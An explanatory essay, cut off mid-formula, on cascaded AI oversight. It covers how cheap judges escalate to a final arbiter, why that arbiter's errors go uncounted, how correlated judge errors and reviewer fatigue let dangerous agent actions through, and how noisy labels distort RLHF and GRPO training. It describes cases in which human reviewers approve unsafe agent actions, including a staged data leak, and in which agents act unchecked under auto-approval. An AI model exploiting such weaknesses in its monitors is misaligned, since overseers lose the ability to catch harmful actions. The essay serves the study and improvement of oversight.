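# Treating the final judge in AI oversight as infallible, and what it costs

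## How layered oversight works and why the last verdict is taken as true

Layered oversight checks an AI system's work with a series of increasingly expensive judges. A cheap judge looks at every output, more expensive judges look at the ones it could not settle, and the last judge's verdict is final. Developers use layered oversight to grade models, label training data for new ones, and decide whether an AI agent may take an action. Most of these systems record the last verdict as the truth. But the last judge also makes mistakes, and because nobody reviews its verdicts, the systems record those mistakes as truth too.

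Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, and a customer asks it for a function that counts the working days between two dates. After the assistant writes the function, a small language model reads the code and estimates the probability that it is correct. The system accepts the function if the estimate is above 0.95 and rejects it if the estimate is below 0.05. This time the estimate is 0.6, so the system sends the function to a larger, more expensive model. That model's estimate is also inconclusive, so the function goes to a human engineer, who reads it for three minutes and clicks "correct". But the function miscounts whenever a public holiday falls on a weekend. The database now labels a faulty function "correct", and no later step in the system will reveal the error.

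In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge, which is called escalation. The appeal is that this saves money. In the cascade that *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes, the stronger judge costs money only on the escalated cases. The final arbiter is the judge whose verdict no one in the system reviews. Here it is the engineer, but it can also be a panel, a model or a suite of automatic tests. Ground truth is the correct answer to the question before the judge, while the label is whatever the system records. A label usually holds a single verdict, but it can also hold a probability or a vote share, in which case it is called a soft label. If the arbiter declines to give a verdict (abstention), the case has no label.

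### Kinds of error

Accepting a wrong output is a false positive, and rejecting a right one is a false negative. A judge who reads 1,000 functions, 800 right and 200 wrong, might accept 760 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that a judge accepts, here 0.95. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts, here 0.50. Youden's index (J) is TPR minus FPR, here 0.45. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a J of 0 and provides no information about which are right. If J is negative, the judge's approval is evidence that an output is wrong.

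This judge is right in 860 cases out of 1,000, but someone who accepted all 1,000 without reading them would be right in 800, with a J of 0. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, encountered the same problem when they had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exams. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with an accuracy of 84%, but GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of that exam right, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. On another exam, with images, GPT-5.5 as judge accepted 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.44.

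TPR and FPR measure how often errors occur, but not whether they follow a pattern. An error is random if, given whether the output is right, it does not depend on the question or the output. For example, the engineer's finger might slip, which could happen on any function. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the output, so it recurs. An engineer who trusts well-commented code, for instance, will keep approving bad functions with good comments. If a model in training can learn to produce the property, the error is an exploitable false positive, and comments are easy to write.

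*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) draws these distinctions in a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, where systematic errors are common. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In one audit the survey cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. Applying these terms to people as well as software is an inference, though a small one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings.

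Two judges have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cheap judge, JEV, made 75 errors on a standard test and the stronger judge, GPT-6, made 24. Both were wrong on 15 of the same items. Choosing the correct judge whenever either was right would have scored 95.7%, which implies a test of about 350 items. If the errors had been independent, about five would have overlapped. Escalating from JEV to GPT-6 cannot correct the 15 shared errors. Extra judges therefore add less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, are worth about two independent votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) estimate that a panel of 21 judge configurations is worth about 2.6.

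### Where the final arbiter sits

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model does most of the judging, but it is trained on the human labels as if they were true. Who has the final say varies among the best-known projects, which Coyne (2026) reviews in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, the researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The raters were therefore a middle tier, and the researchers were the final judges. In a project of the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let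 crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, so a crowdworker's choice was generally final.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The model writes several responses to a question, and the program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The key or the test suite is the final arbiter. Gupta and Joshi write that the method assumes the checker is correct. They cite wrong reference material affecting 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on steps in mathematical reasoning. Since a person usually wrote the key, an error that looks mechanical may well come from a human mistake.

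Debate is a proposed method for judging work that is too hard for the judge to evaluate alone. Two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides, and a human who knows less than either decides which is right. The theory of debate commonly models that human as an oracle. AISI describes the general idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Such a scheme still assumes that the judge is reliable, but on the small question at the end of the argument rather than on the original problem.

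The final arbiter can also be a reviewer who approves an agent's work or takes it over. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and an oversight policy accepted the verdict or sent the case to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). But to reach a target of 76% for human and machine together, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These percentages depend on how often the clinician is right. The framework allows for this by having whoever specifies a deployment include a model of the human oversight, along with the reliability target and the costs.

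In AI control, the study of how to limit the harm a possibly hostile model can do, researchers usually assume that human audits are limited in number but correct.

### Verdicts that define and verdicts that report

In all of these settings, it matters whether the arbiter's label records a preference or a factual judgment. A customer who chooses the green logo over the blue one settles which logo the designer should deliver, so the choice can't be factually wrong. An engineer who marks a function as correct can be wrong, because the mark is evidence about what the code does and doesn't change how the code behaves.

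Coyne sorts the possible roles of an RLHF rater into extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, the rater stands in for the system's designers, who may freely overrule the rater because the aim is to match their own preferences. Under evidence, the rater provides evidence about something that is true regardless of the rater's opinion. Under authority, a representative group of raters has the right to decide, and its decision is binding because of who made it. Coyne leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral chatbot tone largely to the designers, because it has no objective answer. Raters supply evidence on matters of fact, such as whether the chatbot's advice on the dose of a medicine is correct.

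The same judgment can therefore be fallible at one tier of oversight and infallible at the next. A rater hired to apply the designers' taste to new cases can misjudge that taste, but the designers themselves cannot, at least not in the way an engineer can misjudge code. Offensiveness is harder to classify. Coyne holds that community standards decide it and that there is no objective fact about it, but a single rater can still be badly wrong about what the community thinks.

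Real instructions tend to mix matters of fact, such as truthfulness, with qualities that are partly matters of taste, such as helpfulness. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater given this instruction would not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a private view. When a rater prefers one answer about drug doses to another, no one can tell from the record whether the tone or the dose decided it. Coyne proposes collecting a separate judgment on each quality, which would at least let us ask whether each label can be false.

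Even when a question is purely one of preference, a person's recorded answer may not match what they want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as a chain in which a person's values lead to a judgment, and the judgment leads to a recorded signal. Each link has a limited information-theoretic capacity, so the record can carry no more information about what the person wants than the link with the lower capacity allows. For example, a rater who has forty seconds per comparison may pick the longer answer, but choose the other one if given an hour to think.

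Every label can arguably be treated as evidence, with the person's considered preference as the fact. But running the code exposes the engineer's mistake, while a hasty preference is exposed only if the same person thinks again, and there is no agreed point at which that thinking is finished. AISI's work on human error keeps to the clearer case by assuming that an output has some quality that is knowable in theory, even if the rater cannot see it at once. An arbiter's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) make straightforward sense only under that assumption.

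### Why review stops, and what that does not show

Expert time is expensive, so another review is worth paying for only if the errors it would catch would cost more than the review. Anyone who stops reviewing for this reason has judged the remaining error rate tolerable. Setting that rate to zero ignores the errors they decided to accept.

Organisations also need someone who can close a case and answer for the result. Coyne observes that people with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. This makes authority useful when there is no correct answer. But an arbiter's authority is not evidence that they found the correct answer when there is one, just as an appeal court's ruling is not right merely because it ends the case.

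Any judge added to check another judge also needs checking. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, argues that endless chains of monitors are inevitable wherever the truth is unknown and nobody wants to trust the experts. In practice, the chain has to stop at some final judge. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, has more layers of review than most. A human rater assesses each audited conversation, a reviewer who can see the rater's judgment checks it, and a third person looks at flagged cases. The benchmark then counts every disagreement between its automatic verifiers and the final human label as the verifier's error. The extra layers may well make the final label better, but the last verdict still goes unreviewed, and a reviewer who has already seen the rater's answer may share the rater's mistake. Comparing judges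 with one another can reveal that someone has erred, but, as Corrada-Emmanuel concedes, it gives no warning when all of them agree on a wrong answer.

So it is reasonable to stop at a final judge, but treating that judge as infallible is an extra assumption, which some researchers state openly. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study a classifier that decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a human reviewer "whom we assume to be perfect". In their equations, a reviewed case adds no expected false positives or false negatives. They call this "a deliberate choice", because they wanted to study the effects of the thresholds and the review budget, which reviewer error would have obscured.

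Treating the final judge as infallible is defensible as a modelling decision, but it means the results describe a system with a perfect human in it. The researchers estimate that their company's record-matching software achieves an F1 score (a measure that falls with both false positives and false negatives) above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of cases. They had no answer key for that batch of cases, and present the figure as a demonstration that the procedure runs.

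Wu and Sarwate (2024), in *Learning To Help*, note that earlier research on classifiers that hand hard cases to an expert often treats the expert as "an oracle with perfect accuracy". Their own model applies one penalty for consulting the expert and another when the expert is wrong. When the top judge is itself a language model, most pipelines either take its outputs as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several wordings, without modelling the judge's error at all, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

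The assumption that the human's final verdict is true is weakest for difficult outputs, which are the ones most likely to reach the human in a cascade. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people may struggle to assess long or complex outputs, and that their labels may then no longer be a reliable ground truth.

Choi and colleagues, who assume perfect human labels in their main analysis and drop the assumption in an appendix, show what it does to a simple measurement. Let θ be the true share of right outputs. The share that the arbiter marks as right is

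TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ),

and this differs from θ by FPR × (1 − θ) − (1 − TPR) × θ. Give the engineer a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 78%, and a model that is right 30% of the time scores 35.5%. The strong model looks worse than it is and the weak one looks better, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 42.5, which is 50 times the engineer's J of 0.85. More labels from the same engineer only pin down the wrong figures more precisely.

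The problem also affects the cheaper judges, because developers measure them against the arbiter. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that researchers justify language-model judges by their agreement with human judgments that might not be valid. With the engineer's error rates and the stronger of the two models, a flawless cheap judge would appear wrong in 6% of cases, while a judge that repeated all the engineer's mistakes would score 100%.

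## How errors pass through a cascade and a human escalation queue

Every label in a cascade comes either from the cheap judge or from the final arbiter, so the total error is the sum of what each of them gets wrong. Let s be the share of cases that go up to the arbiter, e_low the cheap judge's error rate on the cases it keeps, and e_top the arbiter's error rate on the cases it receives. The total error rate is

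E = (1 − s) × e_low + s × e_top.

Each additional tier in a cascade adds another term of the same form. Developers can estimate e_low by having a person check a sample of the cases that the cheap judge kept. Nobody checks the arbiter, so developers often set e_top to zero, which removes the second term.

### The missing term in SynthAVE

SynthAVE, a dataset that Scarinci and colleagues built at Amazon, shows how much this can matter. It contains 12,726 product texts, each with a claim about the product (for example, that a laptop stand is silver) and a label for whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. A program generated the texts and the original labels, and a panel of 21 judge configurations then voted on each item. On 88.9% of the items, the panel's majority matched the program's label, and the label stood without human review. A domain expert decided the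 other 1,416 items (11.1%). Disagreement between the program and the panel triggered escalation, rather than a judge's low confidence, but the same formula applies.

To estimate e_low, an annotator checked 400 of the agreed items and overturned none of the 100 with a unanimous panel vote and 12 (4%) of the 300 with a split vote. Split votes make up 59.2% of the agreed items, so e_low is 0.592 × 4%, or 2.37%. Scarinci and colleagues set e_top to zero, stating that they assume the expert is correct. The total error is then 0.889 × 2.37%, or 2.1%, and they report a label accuracy of 97.9%.

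If the expert is wrong on 10% of the disputed items, the total error is 3.2%. If the expert is wrong on 30% of them, it is 5.4%, more than two and a half times the published figure. Above about 19%, the expert contributes more errors to the dataset than the machines do. The published confidence interval for the accuracy (96.7% to 99.0%) doesn't account for the expert's errors, because it reflects only the size of the audit sample. An expert error rate of 11% would put the true accuracy just below the interval's lower bound.

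These expert error rates are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real one. Scarinci and colleagues say they cannot bound it with a single annotator, and call this the main limitation of their protocol. A second annotator agreed with the first on 395 of the 400 audited items, but the program and the panel had already agreed on all 400, and the second annotator never saw the 1,416 disputed items. The panel had split on all five items where the two annotators disagreed.

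The disputed items are probably much harder. The published counts imply that on 160 of them, the expert rejected both the program's label and the panel's and chose the only other one of the three options. I would not assume that the expert is always right when all three parties disagree.

### Escalated cases are the hard ones

The arbiter's accuracy on a general test is the wrong value for e_top, because a cascade escalates the cases that look difficult.

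*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-6 is wrong on 10.0% of 4,850 test items. Suppose the cheaper judge, JEV, keeps the items on which its confidence is at least 0.9 and escalates the rest to GPT-6. JEV is wrong on 5.3% of the 3,744 items it keeps, and GPT-6 is wrong on 5.6% of the same items. But GPT-6 is wrong on 25.0% of the 1,106 items that JEV escalates. Using GPT-6's average error rate for the escalated items gives a predicted total error of 0.772 × 5.3% + 0.228 × 10.0%, or 6.4%. With the correct rate of 25.0%, the total is 9.8%, so the prediction is about a third too low. Escalation was still worthwhile, since JEV would have been wrong on 32.3% of the escalated items.

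The arbiter's error rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. On the 214 items where JEV's confidence is below 0.6, GPT-6 is wrong 30.4% of the time. A developer who lowers the threshold to save money therefore sends the arbiter fewer cases, but those cases are harder on average.

Some of these errors are mistakes in the answer key rather than mistakes by GPT-6. A team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts re-examined 26 items from HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, on which both judges had been marked wrong. The evidence did not support the official label on 24 of them. Much of this label noise is in the low-confidence items, so the answer key, the experiment's final arbiter, seems least reliable on the same cases that the cascade escalates.

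GPT-6 is a model, so extending the point to human arbiters is an inference, but it has some direct support. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) collected three to five human judgments on each of a set of paired chatbot answers. An average of 90.2% of people sided with the majority on the pairs that the automatic judges were confident enough to decide, compared with 81.5% on the pairs that the judges declined to decide. The share of dissenters nearly doubled, from 9.8% to 18.5%. Dissent is not the same as error, especially on a question of preference, but one person's judgment is a less reliable guide even to the majority view on the declined pairs than on the others.

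### How Trust or Escalate controls the lower tiers

Jung and colleagues designed their cascade to judge which of two answers is better and to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with human verdicts. The user chooses that rate, such as 90%, and it applies to the cases the cascade decides.

The procedure first measures the judge's confidence. When language models state their own confidence, they tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is lower when the five simulated annotators disagree. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its actual rate of agreement) from 0.196 to 0.039.

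The system then needs a threshold above which to trust the judge. Jung and colleagues take a calibration set of 500 pairs with human labels and count how often the judge disagrees with those labels on the pairs it would accept at a candidate threshold. A small sample can look good by luck, so they use an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate, which is the highest true rate that would still produce as few disagreements as were observed at least 10% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts 200 pairs and the target is 90% agreement. Twelve disagreements give a bound of about 9%, which passes. Fifteen give a bound of about 10.5%, which fails even though the observed rate is only 7.5%.

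Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best would again let luck affect the choice. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by starting with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowering it step by step while the bound stays within the target. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. A bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 10%.

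The cascade applies such a threshold at each tier. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges every pair. Pairs on which its confidence falls below the threshold go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those on which GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. All three models are old, but the statistical argument holds for any judges, as long as the calibration pairs resemble the new ones.

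On TL;DR, with a target of 90%, the cascade decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split of the data. The two cheaper models made more than half of the decisions. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every pair alone. With a threshold that Jung and colleagues chose from the observed disagreement rate, without the safety margin, it decided 57.7% of the pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs.

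The guarantee does not cover the 44.3% of pairs on which the cascade abstained. In a layered system, these pairs would go to a person, and according to the measurements above, people agree least on them. In the formula, the procedure limits e_low but does not change e_top. If 44.3% of cases are escalated and the arbiter is wrong on a tenth of them, that adds 4.4 percentage points to the total error.

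### Agreement with a fallible human is not accuracy

Even on the cases the cascade decides, the guarantee is about agreement with the human label. If the label records which summary a person prefers, agreement is arguably what the developer wants. On a factual question, the human can be wrong, so the cascade's decisions can meet the guarantee with a wide range of accuracies.

Take questions with a yes-or-no answer. Let a be the share of cases on which the judge agrees with the human, h the share on which the human is wrong, and x the share on which both are wrong. The judge is right when it agrees with a human who is right (a − x) and when it disagrees with a human who is wrong (h − x). Its accuracy is therefore

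a + h − 2x.

If a judge agrees with a human on 90% of cases and the human is wrong on 10%, the judge's accuracy is 1 − 2x, where x is the share of all cases in which the judge repeats the human's mistake. This share can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the judge avoids all the human's mistakes, the human is wrong in every disagreement and the judge is 100% accurate. If the judge repeats all of them, it is wrong on those 10% of cases and on the 10% where it disagrees, so its accuracy is 80%. A larger calibration set labeled by the same people cannot narrow this range, because it provides no information about x.

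Raising the agreement target does not solve the problem either, because a judge that agreed with this human 100% of the time would also be 90% accurate.

If the judge's errors were independent of the human's, any mistakes by the judge would push agreement below 90%, so a judge that reached 90% would have to be perfect. How much a developer can conclude from agreement therefore depends on whether the judge and the human make the same mistakes. The relevant h is the human's error rate on the cases the judge accepts, which is probably lower than their overall rate because those cases are easier.

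### Mistakes that escalation cannot repair

A cascade corrects a cheap judge's mistake only if the judge is unsure enough to escalate the case and the arbiter then gets it right. Mistakes the judge is confident about never reach the arbiter. A developer could escalate more cases to catch them, but escalating a case doesn't help if the arbiter makes the same mistake.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a piece of work. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-scored texts and checked how three language models (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) had judged the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. That baseline is high because the judges all tend to score lower than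 people do. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the baseline from how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

The pattern also held for a second fast judge, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did not help much, and repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors.

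Rao and Callison-Burch then replayed cascades on the recorded verdicts. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, no cascade that began with JEV and fell back on one of the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. The cascades could still save money.

Some of JEV's confident errors may be defensible readings of an unclear criterion, or the human label may be wrong. Of these errors, 72 come from sets where several people scored each item, and those people disagreed with one another on 62 and were unanimous on only ten. The study is strong evidence that the models judge items alike, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes.

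Escalation can correct more errors on other tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that GPT-6 shared only 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs from JudgeBench and an easier test, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade scored 93.4%, slightly above the 92.5% that GPT-6 scored alone. Escalation likely helps more on these tasks because a stronger model can work out many of the answers step by step, whereas a rubric can leave every model guessing at the same unstated convention.

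A panel of models at the top has the same weakness, and its verdicts can look more certain than they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, treats agreement more cautiously, as a sign that the label may be right or that the judges may share a bias.

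A human arbiter may be better than another model at catching these shared mistakes. In all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets with graded scores, the automatic judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, so people at least disagree with the models' shared opinion. It is an inference that they would also do so in an escalation queue, where the reviewer may see the model's verdict first and has many other cases waiting.

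### When the reviewer gets tired

So far e_top has been fixed for a given set of escalated cases. But a person who reviews 500 cases a day may be less careful than one who reviews five. If so, e_top rises with s, and each additional escalation makes the reviewer slightly less accurate on all later cases.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent that wants to run commands and edit files. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring actions and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The probability that the reviewer judges an action correctly is

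r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of escalations so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th case, is right 60% of the time by the 45th, and is right only 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or the tired reviewer approves it. Escalating fewer actions increases the guard's misses but reduces the reviewer's.

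| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulated system, with a capacity of 25, escalating every action to the human reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating only 64% of actions lets 42% through.

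Turan chose the fatigue curve's slope, floor of 0.2 and perfect start without fitting them to any data on people, and he says that the result follows from the assumed curve. With a gentler slope, full escalation could well be the best policy. The formula also leaves out any recovery, even after a night's sleep. To measure disagreement about risk, Turan used three reviewer personas played by a language model (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance). They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

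The table's percentages should therefore carry little weight, but its structure is useful. If accuracy falls with load, the reviewer's error rate depends on the escalation rate, so a developer cannot choose the escalation rate first and look up the error rate afterwards.

### What measurements of human reviewers show

Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is too generous. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless, but several steps earlier it filled that file with raw invoice data. Each volunteer made 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and half of the proposals were unsafe. The volunteers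 saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved (FPR) | Legitimate actions approved (TPR) | Youden's J | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 38.6 s |
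| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33.2 s |

Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, though they had barely had time to get tired. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain, since it is 7.9 points after adjustment with an interval that includes zero. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited from social media, so trained reviewers might do better. But real queues usually contain far fewer unsafe actions, and people who rarely find a problem may look less carefully. The volunteers also took about twice as long per decision with the better displays as with the short description, which matters if reviewers' time and attention are limited.

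Reviewers may miss errors without noticing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed the defects.

The best data on how reviewers change over time come from open-source software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Reviewers who became more approving also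 tended to comment less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

This fits the idea that people stop looking closely, but it does not measure Turan's curve. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. The change also happened over months, whereas Turan's reviewer tires within a single run of 125 actions. To settle the matter, a study would have to track each reviewer's accuracy over a long run of cases. In the approval experiment, Hossain and colleagues scored every decision and logged its order, but each volunteer made only 12 decisions.

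Some users respond to the load by giving up on review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that AI agents caused with people's files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval for every action because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. With automatic approval, no case reaches a human, so the agent's own decision is final. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed decision.

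## What random errors in the final label do to training

Developers train new models on a final arbiter's labels, so the arbiter's mistakes can change how a model behaves as well as how it scores. Random errors are the simplest case. An arbiter who picks the wrong label one time in ten, regardless of the question or answer, weakens the training signal without pushing it towards any particular mistake. In theory, a model can still learn the right behaviour from these labels if the arbiter does better than chance, though more slowly. In practice, random errors often lower the quality of the finished model too.

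### Flipped preferences

Suppose people compare two answers, A and B, and prefer A with probability p. Random mistakes then reverse a fraction η of the recorded verdicts. The record favours A either because people preferred A and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η)p, or because they preferred B and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − p). The observed preference rate is the sum,

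η + (1 − 2η)p.

If p is 0.9 and η is 0.1, the observed rate is 0.82. A reward model usually treats the difference in reward between two answers as the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). The learned gap therefore shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The ranking stays the same for any η below 0.5, because A still wins most of the recorded comparisons.

But label errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. With the same η, a preference of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.41, while a preference of 0.99 gives 2.11 instead of 4.60. The observed rate can't go above 0.9, so no learned gap can exceed 2.20, however bad the worse answer is. A reward model trained on these labels would rank a dangerous answer below a safe one but underestimate how much worse people think it is.

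Random errors also make each label less informative. The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, so training needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons as it would with error-free labels when η is 0.1, and four times as many when η is 0.25.

The higher figure may be realistic. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts annotator agreement at about 63% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made independent random errors, each would be wrong about 24.5% of the time. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the dataset's labels are noise. Some of the disagreement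 probably reflects differences in taste, though.

Im and Li study methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the trained model can rank new pairs almost perfectly with up to just under 50% of the labels flipped, if there are enough comparisons and the two kinds of example are easy to tell apart. The proof assumes that the examples form two clusters in the model's internal representation and that training stops early. When the clusters overlap, the model needs far more data to tolerate the same noise. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell as they flipped more labels, and how quickly it fell also depended on the data.

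Many poor labels can train a better model than a few good ones. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the human ones only 57–62% of the time, but models trained on them beat models trained on the 500 human labels alone. The formula makes this plausible. At 60% accuracy, η is 0.4 and each label is worth about 4% of a clean one, so 50,000 are worth about 2,000 clean labels. This is only a rough guide because the classifier's errors are unlikely to be purely random.

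Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how a less accurate reward model affects training in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They used HelpSteer3, a set of open-ended questions with pairs of answers rated by people, to produce three reward models that picked the preferred answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with each one. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 4% against the one trained with the 75% reward model, and 25% against the one trained with the 65% reward model. Three graduate students who judged the answers reached similar conclusions.

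Losing the first ten points of accuracy did little harm, but losing the next ten did a lot. Accuracy wasn't the only difference between the reward models, though. The 65% model's scores were bunched together even when they were in the right order, which also weakens the training signal. The models' errors also arose naturally and may well follow a pattern, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random flips.

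### How GRPO uses right-or-wrong verdicts

In RLVR, the label is a verdict on a single answer. The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the rewards of 1 or 0 for a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

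If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose the checker mistakenly rejected one right answer and accepted one wrong one. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one the checker accepted.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens on average. Let b be the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad. The average reward is

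m = TPR × (1 − b) + FPR × b,

and the standard deviation σ is √(m(1 − m)). A right answer receives a reward of TPR on average, and a wrong answer receives FPR. GRPO subtracts the same average from both and divides both by the same σ, so in a large group the expected difference between their advantages is

(TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ.

The share of bad answers then changes over time at the rate

db/dt = −α × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

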